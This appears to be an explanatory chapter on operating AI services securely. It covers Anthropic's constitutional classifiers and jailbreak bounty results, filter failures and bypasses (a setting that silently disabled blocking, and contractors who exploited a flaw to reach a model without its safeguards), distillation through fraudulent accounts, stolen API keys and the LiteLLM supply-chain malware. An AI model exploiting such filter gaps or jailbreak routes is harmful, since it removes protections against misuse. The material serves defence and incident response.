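The largest recent survey of preparedness is a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy. More than 3,400 of them responded. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system. Among European respondents, whose answers ISACA (2026) released separately, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt a system and only 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

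These numbers are worrying, but they measure what the respondents knew, and many of them are auditors or privacy specialists who would never halt a system themselves. Some of their colleagues on call may know which key to revoke. The 32% who gave a time under an hour may also be too optimistic, since the poll asked for an estimate, whether or not they had ever tried it. Even an hour is four times the 15 minutes that OWASP's example allows for starting to contain a critical incident.

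## How Anthropic filters hostile inputs and spots hostile accounts

A filter can block a hostile request in a fraction of a second, before anyone has to decide what to shut down. Anthropic has published two detailed papers on its own filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers and first used on live models in May 2025. The filters are meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't block a request for an undeserved refund from the online shop's refund tool. But the shop faces the same questions with its own filters about cost, wrongful blocks and what to do when a filter breaks.

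### What the classifiers screen

The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. In one example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), explaining school chemistry is on the harmless list and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the harmful one. A language model writes sample conversations for both lists, software rephrases and translates them, and engineers train the classifiers on the results. When the threat changes, engineers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Without the harmless list, the classifiers block too many innocent questions.

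The 2025 design had two classifiers. One scored the user's message, and the other scored the reply token by token as the model produced it and stopped the reply if the score passed a threshold. Scoring the reply this way let the user start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the whole reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems built this way, and people often confuse the results. The first was a deliberately strict prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic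 could not have offered it to customers.

The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds that the engineers had left out of the training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

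The 95% figure covers a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Attackers who adapt in this way have defeated many published defences. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### What changed in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the reply together with the message that prompted it. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more computing, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

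Anthropic used a cascade in which a first stage that takes little compute screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a better classifier that takes more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads only to a second check that the user never notices.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a model works on a reply, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

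p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The engine has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the score over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

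The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's result at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Most of the saving comes from using a first-stage probe that needs almost no compute and sending less traffic to the second-stage classifier. An earlier version of the cascade had a separate first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and sent on about 10% of traffic. It therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on all traffic. With the probe sending on 5.5% of traffic, that share falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

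| System | Computing overhead (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for message and reply | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The figures for compute overhead are the most convincing because they roughly agree. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4, and 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead would be 0.8%.

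The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures were also measured differently. The 0.38% was an increase over a baseline in a sample of conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without blocking it. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it includes any harmful queries the system rightly flagged, so flagged harmless queries were at most 0.05% of traffic.

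The security result is promising but rests on a single serious jailbreak, which testers found in about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours on the final system. A serious jailbreak was defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 such jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed the test, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top prize to $35,000. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, after a lot of effort.

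### How the filters behave in live service

Anthropic has since applied much broader filters to Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites the company's estimate that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. That can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity and some AI development work.

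In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules in consultation with experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). Biology blocks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is now allowed to help people look for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction came from changing the rules to allow more, so it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

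When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's own apps by default send it to a less capable Opus model and notify the user. A mistaken block therefore does less harm, since someone with an innocent question about a blood test still gets an answer.

Companies that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the success code 200 with a stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The shop's gateway would count that response as a success, so its SLI has to take the stop reason into account.

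The filters also check files, search results and anything else the model receives. If the shop's assistant retrieved a product review that discussed toxins, the filter might block a customer who had asked only about delivery. The shop can trace the block to the review only if it has saved a record of which documents the assistant retrieved, along with the filter's decision.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filters. It does this for requests involving biology, attempts to copy the model, or AI development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. That limit seems sensible, because otherwise many customers would pay for requests blocked by mistake.

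### Running a filter like any other service

The shop depends on its filter much as it depends on its payments system, so the filter needs its own targets, including one for latency. If replies should start within two seconds, and retrieval and the model normally take 1.6, that leaves 0.4 seconds for the gateway and the input filter. The shop might give the filter 0.2. It could also avoid most of that delay by running the filter during retrieval, as long as nothing reaches a tool before the filter finishes.

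The slowest checks matter more than the average. Suppose a typical check takes 0.05 seconds, but one in a hundred takes longer than the 0.2 seconds allowed. Out of the shop's ten million monthly requests, 100,000 will time out, and the shop has to decide whether to let them through. A tighter time limit makes these filter failures more common.

An SLO for wrongful blocks might allow the filter to stop at most 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 5,000 a month. Software can't count these, because the filter has classified every request it blocks as hostile, so staff have to review a sample. If the filter blocks 6,000 requests in a month and reviewers judge 240 out of a random 300 to be harmless, the estimate is 4,800 wrongful blocks, give or take about 270. That range includes 5,000, so the shop would need to review more blocks to tell whether it has met the target.

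The shop should also measure the rate of wrongful blocks separately for different kinds of question. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the shop gets many of those from people descaling kettles. If the filter wrongly blocks 4,000 of the 100,000 requests a month about cleaning products, it is stopping 4% of them, even though the overall rate meets the target.

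New filter rules need the same gradual release as any other change. A shadow deployment is a good start because it can't block anyone and lets the team compare the old and new rules on the same traffic. If the old rules block 170 requests a day and the new ones 150, the new rules may be allowing 60 requests that the old ones blocked and blocking 40 that the old ones allowed. Reviewers should read those 100 requests first. The team can then apply the new rules to 1% of traffic to see how customers react when the filter blocks them.

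The team learns little from a shadow deployment about attacks the filter misses, so it should also run a fixed set of known attacks before each release. During an attack, the team may not have time for all this. It can reasonably deploy a narrow emergency rule that blocks one malicious document at once, provided the rule expires after a day or two. Someone then has to renew the rule or test it properly.

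Anthropic released its August biology update in stages. Its own apps and API got the new classifier on 6 August, with four cloud platforms to follow. In the meantime, the same question could pass on one platform and be blocked on another. Operators should log the filter's version with each decision, or they could waste hours trying to reproduce a block on the wrong version.

### When the filter stops working

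If the filter times out or crashes, the service can either stop the request (fail closed) or let it through unfiltered (fail open).

The case for failing open is that most requests are harmless. If the filter is down for 0.1% of the month (43 minutes), about 10,000 of the shop's requests arrive in that time. Failing closed would reject them all and use up the whole error budget of a 99.9% SLO. If one request in 100,000 is hostile, failing open would admit 0.1 hostile requests on average.

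That average holds only if attackers don't know the filter is down. An attacker who notices the failure, or can cause it, will send far more hostile inputs than usual while it lasts. Failing closed removes this opportunity, but it also lets anyone who can overload the filter take the whole service offline.

It makes sense to base the decision on what the request could do. The shop's assistant can keep explaining the returns policy without a filter, but it should lose the refund tool and staff should handle refunds until the filter is working again. For Anthropic's weapons filters, failing closed is the better choice, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it.

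A filter can also stop working without producing an error. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article by The Next Web, summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

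Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack tests. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but said that finding it made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

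An alert for too few blocks could have revealed the problem much sooner. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day. The true rate for contractors could be quite different, but a day without flags on a busy platform is worth investigating. The alert has to use the gateway's list of routes, because a route that has stopped logging may disappear from the filter's dashboard.

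A more direct check is to send a harmless test phrase that the filter has instructions to block along every route once an hour. If the service answers it, the on-call responder gets a page. The test should also confirm that the reply stops. In the 2025 trials, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that gave users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they regard reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

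### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical example, a large provider handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them hostile. Its filter detects 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. These rates resemble Anthropic's, but the 95% comes from its 2025 system and the 0.05% from its 2026 system. The number of hostile requests is invented.

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

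false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

This filter is good enough for blocking, since it wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. But if every alarm sent a page, the on-call responder would get one every 17 seconds, and more than 98% of the pages would be false alarms.

If the filter caught all 100 hostile requests, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

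A slower second check can remove many of the false alarms. Anthropic backs up its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones, which look for possible jailbreaks afterwards. If such a check kept 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false alarms would remain, so 64% would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. That is too optimistic, because a harmless question about poisons is likely to confuse both. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. A second check of a different kind is therefore more useful than another copy of the first.

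The provider can also wait for several linked events before paging anyone. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and an account triggers a page after three flags in a day. If false alarms fell at random, harmless accounts across the whole service would trigger a page only about once every two months. Five attackers who each sent 20 hostile requests would almost certainly all trigger pages.

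In practice, false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to chemistry teachers and the filter wrongly flags 5% of their questions, about 11 or 12 of the teachers will reach three flags each day. The responder will learn to ignore these pages.

The decision to page a responder should depend on different kinds of evidence. Three flagged questions from a teacher's old account are probably innocent, but three from an hour-old account that shares a payment card with a banned account are much more suspicious. The provider can still block a single flagged input automatically and leave it for the next day's review. It still pages the responder for the first confirmed disclosure of private data.

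### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Three flags per account won't catch an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, and a content filter may find nothing wrong with any individual request. Both problems arise when a company copies a model through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model on them. This can give the copier some of the original model's abilities without its weights. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude.

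Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
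| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so limits on individual accounts would have done little to stop the copying. According to Anthropic, companies that resell access to Claude managed many of the accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

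Anthropic spotted the copying by looking at many accounts together. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability such as coding or using tools. Normal customers ask about a much wider range of things.

A provider can combine such signals using odds. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copying network. Sharing a payment card with many other accounts is 200 times as common among these accounts as among honest ones, synchronised timing is 50 times as common, and near-identical prompts are 20 times as common. An account with all three signals then has these odds of belonging to a network:

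(1 ÷ 9,999) × 200 × 50 × 20 ≈ 20 to 1

Together, the three signals put the probability of copying at about 95%, although no single signal would raise it above 2%. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the signals are independent among both honest accounts and copiers, which they often aren't. An honest company that runs one program through several accounts on the same card will show all three signals for one innocent reason. A person should therefore review the group before the provider closes its accounts.

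Closing accounts one at a time has limited effect, because the resellers replace them. Mapping the whole network first and then closing it disrupts the copying more, but the copying continues in the meantime. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This was useful evidence of what the copiers wanted, but it also suggests that they had access to the new model.

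Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect patterns of copying and tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and said it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying. Fable 5's filters now also block suspected copying attempts.

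Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution to the three companies, and that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their platforms, but it hasn't published the metadata outsiders would need to check this. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic competes with these companies, and in the same post it used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of this makes the accusation false, and the evidence Anthropic describes is specific. Showing that accounts belong together is much easier than showing who runs them, but an operator can close a network of fraudulent accounts without knowing who is behind it.

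### Stolen API keys

An API key is a secret that a provider uses to identify which customer to charge for a request. Someone who steals a key doesn't need a fraudulent account, because their requests appear to come from the real customer. Those requests may also contain nothing that a content filter would block. The first sign of the theft may be an unexpected bill or an error caused by the customer's quota running out.

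Suppose the shop normally spends £1,000 a day on its model, with about £70 in the busiest hour and £10 in the hour after 3 a.m. A thief starts using the shop's key at night and adds £60 an hour. An alarm set at £140 an hour would not go off, because the total after 3 a.m. would be only £70, which is normal in the afternoon. An alarm that compared each hour with the same hour in previous weeks would detect spending at seven times the usual level. If the shop waited for the monthly bill, the thief could spend more than £40,000.

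The shop can also compare the provider's count of requests with its own. Every genuine request passes through the shop's gateway and has a trace identifier. If the provider charges for 361,000 requests in a day and the gateway recorded 333,000, someone may be using the key from elsewhere. Automatic retries explain some differences, so the team needs to know how large the gap usually is. This comparison can reveal a thief who spends too little to set off the spending alarm.

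A quota limits the loss from a stolen key, but if a thief uses it up, customers' requests fail and the responder gets a page that looks like an ordinary capacity problem. The runbook for quota errors should include a check for unfamiliar usage before anyone raises the limit. Giving each application its own key and quota also helps, because then a thief with the staff assistant's key can't shut down the customer assistant.

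After confirming that a key was stolen, the responder has to choose whether to revoke it before or after switching the service to a new one. If the stolen key can only be used to make model requests, the responder can reasonably switch first, because revoking first would interrupt the service for everyone, while five more minutes of theft at £60 an hour costs £5. If the key also gives access to customers' data, the responder should revoke it immediately and accept the interruption.

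According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

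Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. Spending alarms might not have helped much, since contractors paid to use a model all day already generate a lot of traffic. A better alarm would go off when a key calls a model its owner isn't assigned to use. Better still, the gateway could refuse the request.

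## Malicious code in the LiteLLM gateway, and how to check for tampered weights

A thief can steal many API keys at once by adding malicious code to a program that thousands of companies trust with their keys. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets one application use models from many providers. Programmers usually download it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, which stole passwords and keys from the machines they ran on.

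LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists only those two versions as affected. The maintainers also compared earlier releases, back to 1.78.0, with the project's source code and found no tampering. Public sources describe fairly clearly what the malicious code did, but contain much less information about whom it harmed.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws. They published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy and, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, always installed the newest version without verifying a checksum. Running the malicious version exposed a token for publishing to PyPI, which the attackers used to upload their own versions of LiteLLM without going through its normal release process.

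Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM had automatically downloaded the new version to his machine. The malware had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) quotes the transcripts in which McMahon used Claude to confirm the malicious file in an isolated container.

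Proulx (2026), of Boost Security, found that the attackers then used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the problem. A responder who checked only the project's GitHub page that afternoon could have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

### How long it lasted and whom it hit

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and a 40-minute window would have closed before anyone reported the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours.

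The difference matters when searching old build logs. LiteLLM tells users in its notice to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, which is late enough. But a user-contributed search script in the same notice stops by default at 12:44, almost half an hour before the malware became unavailable by PyPI's figure.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. This is not the number of victims, because one build server may download a package dozens of times a day. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they requested the latest version instead of a specific one.

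Estimates of the number of victims are less reliable. The security company CloudSEK put it at 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The number of pipelines is more than three times the package's download count on PyPI, so it can't simply be a count of pipelines that downloaded the package from there. Copies stored on companies' own servers might explain part of the gap.

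Another company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, as reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain can appear in such an archive because one of its customers had a password stolen, so the figure isn't a count of break-ins either.

The best-known confirmed victim is Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor hadn't confirmed the amount or that the published samples were genuine, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. FutureSearch says it suffered minimal damage and lost no user data.

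### Why attackers want a gateway

The online shop might use one provider for its customer assistant, another for its staff assistant and a third as a backup. Its gateway needs a key for each provider and may also hold a password for the database where it records usage. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* calls such gateways "credential aggregation points".

The March malware searched for server login keys, cloud credentials, database settings and cryptocurrency wallets as well as model keys, according to the official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). It also installed a backdoor, disguised as a telemetry service, that contacted the attackers for further instructions. Deleting the package did not remove the backdoor.

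A gateway also handles every prompt and answer, so someone who controlled the shop's gateway could read customers' conversations or change the system prompt on its way to the model. The advisory doesn't mention the March code doing either, but that code could have downloaded more code that did.

Gateway logs can contain secrets too. Six days before the attack, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug that could write customers' API keys into usage logs and traces in plain text. Teams that log full prompts to help trace injections therefore need to exclude request headers, which aren't necessary for the investigation.

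### What the shop should do, in order

Suppose the shop runs its gateway on LiteLLM. Its build server installed version 1.82.8 at 11:15 on 24 March, the new gateway went live at 11:30, and the on-call responder hears about the malware at 13:30.

| Order | Step | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop deployments | Freeze every build, including scheduled ones |
| 2 | Find every copy | Search running machines, build logs, container images and download caches |
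| 3 | Isolate hosts | Block traffic in and out, but leave the machines switched on |
| 4 | Preserve evidence | Copy disks, memory and network logs |
| 5 | Rebuild | Create new servers with version 1.82.6, after checking its hash |
| 6 | Revoke and replace credentials | Work from a machine that never had the package |

Stopping deployments comes first because each new build could install the malware again. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* describes a similar choice. During the investigation, the foundation disabled a whole class of build tools it had previously allowed, and accepted that some projects' builds would fail.

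Copies of the package can be hard to find. A build server may have installed it, run for three minutes and been deleted, which was long enough for the malicious code to steal the server's keys. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises treating all credentials on any machine or build job that installed a malicious version as exposed. LiteLLM may also have been installed as a dependency of another package, as happened to McMahon. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists several popular packages that depend on it, including DSPy and Agno. In this example, the shop finds the package on three gateway servers, the build server and an analyst's laptop.

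The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. LiteLLM's notice suggested checking the installed version with pip, but pip is a Python program, so the check would have started the malware again on an infected machine. It is safer to search the build logs first and inspect a copy of the disk from another machine.

The team isolates the machines before copying them, so that the malware can't send out more data. Turning them off would also stop it, but would erase anything held only in memory. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Sonatype researchers as saying that rebuilding from a known clean state may be the safest option. Rolling back only the package would restore the gateway's code but leave the backdoor.

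### Replacing keys without losing the new ones

LiteLLM's March notice listed replacing all secrets as the first action, ahead of inspecting the machine. That order is understandable because the attackers already had the stolen keys, but it can expose the new keys too. If the shop puts a new payments key on an infected gateway at 14:00, the backdoor can read it at 14:01. The team will already have marked that key as replaced, so they will think it is safe.

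Something like this may have let the Trivy attackers back in after they first stole a privileged token in late February. Aqua Security replaced its credentials after disclosing that incident on 1 March, but this took a few days and it didn't revoke them all at once. The company wrote in its security advisory, reproduced by GCVE, that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during those days, though it doesn't claim to have proved that they did. It does state in its timeline (Aqua Security, 2026) that credentials it had missed gave the attackers continued access.

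Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore advises revoking every credential at the same time, before issuing any replacements. This causes an outage. If the shop's assistants receive 230 requests a minute and have no working keys for two hours, about 27,600 requests will fail, nearly three times the monthly error budget.

Waiting to revoke keys is also risky. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that after a second compromise of LiteLLM in October, attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malware, to find out which AI models the accounts could use. If rebuilding will take all day, the shop shouldn't leave the old keys working until evening. Once it has isolated the infected machines, it can revoke the keys from a clean laptop and issue new ones only to servers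 it has rebuilt. A two-hour outage is acceptable when the gateway's keys give access to customers' data.

### The key that LiteLLM forgot

The October compromise began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But Jensen and Wang (2026) admit in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that nobody revoked the master key.

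An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The tool contained a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, which gave access to change any of the company's repositories. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens and point the release system at a malicious copy of LiteLLM, then started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

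| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Malicious for 2 h 34 min |
| How the attackers got in | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Master key exposed in May |

LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to one device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Two-person approval therefore gives little protection if one stolen token can switch it off.

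The maintainers learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC and removed it from PyPI by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20 because they had to wake the people with access to that registry. An on-call responder at a company that publishes software should be able to withdraw a release everywhere it is available.

A simple check in May would have exposed the forgotten key. After revoking a credential, the responder tries to use it and keeps its entry in the incident log open until the service rejects it.

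### An inventory that can answer the question quickly

When a package is reported as malicious, the responder needs to know within minutes whether the shop runs it. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a package that programs can use to call Mistral's models. LiteLLM could tell its users that it was unaffected, because its code calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. The responder should be able to give the same kind of answer from the shop's inventory, which has to cover indirect dependencies and build tools such as Trivy.

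PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact version of every package and a hash of its contents. A build that uses a lock file won't install a new version until somebody changes the file. LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the March attack because its build specified exact package versions. But in October, the image labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious build, so companies that had switched to Docker for safety weren't protected unless they had also specified an exact image.

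PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores packages newer than, for example, three days. This delay would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises by a wide margin. An unpinned build that ran once a day at a random time had about a one in ten chance of installing the March malware, and an hourly build would certainly have installed it.

A cooldown also delays security fixes. In 2026 LiteLLM patched a flaw that could have given outsiders access to its gateway's database, and released the fix before publishing the advisory. Attackers can also read an advisory once it is published, so security updates need a way to bypass the cooldown. PyPI notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, provide this bypass by default.

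### Inference engines have flaws too

The inventory should include inference engines. A gateway holds keys, but an engine holds the model's weights in memory, and anyone who takes control of it may be able to copy them or change the model's answers. For example, if the shop runs its output filter, a small model with publicly available weights, on its own servers, the inventory should list the engine that runs it.

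Nvidia's Triton is one engine the gateway might use. On 15 May 2025, the security company Wiz reported a chain of flaws in Triton to Nvidia, warning that an outsider could take over the server without logging in. Nvidia published the fix on 4 August, 81 days later. Until then, operators had no patch to install, but they could let only the gateway reach the engine.

The situation reverses once a fix is public, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw while each operator still has to test and install the update. Nobody can predict how long attackers will need. The four and a half hours in October was how long criminals took to use stolen passwords, which is easier than working out an attack from a patch. Even so, that speed suggests that a monthly update schedule is too slow for an engine exposed to the internet.

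A version number may not show whether an engine is vulnerable. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, another popular engine, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected only installations that used the optional Mooncake component. For each engine, the shop should record the version, the optional features in use, which machines can reach it, and who can update it at night.

### Checking that the weights are the right ones

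Malware on an engine's server could also replace the model. The shop can detect this by comparing the hash of the weights file with the hash of a known-good copy. It should store the reference hash somewhere else, since an intruder who can replace the weights can probably replace a hash saved beside them. The server should compare the hashes each time it loads the model, and should not start if they differ.

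Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not where the first one came from. To let others verify the source, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who controls the private key signed exactly this file. CoSAI published guidance on signing models alongside its incident response framework.

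LiteLLM's October release shows the limits of signing, although it involved software, not weights. The company says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. According to Help Net Security, the build record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, when the real project is BerriAI/litellm. A customer's software could have rejected the release by comparing the recorded source with an approved list.

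LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so attackers have no long-lived key to steal. This change probably wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the attacker used the real pipeline to sign it.

Older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can run code as the engine loads the file. A malicious file could take over the server before the model answers any questions. The safetensors format removes that danger because it stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but the weights themselves can still encode harmful behaviour.

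None of these checks reveals theft, because copying a file leaves its hash unchanged. The shop needs access logs that record who read the weights, from which machine and how much they transferred. An engine normally reads the whole file when it starts, so staff should immediately investigate any full read that happens when no engine started. The logs should be on a separate system, because in October the LiteLLM attacker used a stolen account to delete workflow records that investigators needed.

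### A clean file can contain a hidden trigger

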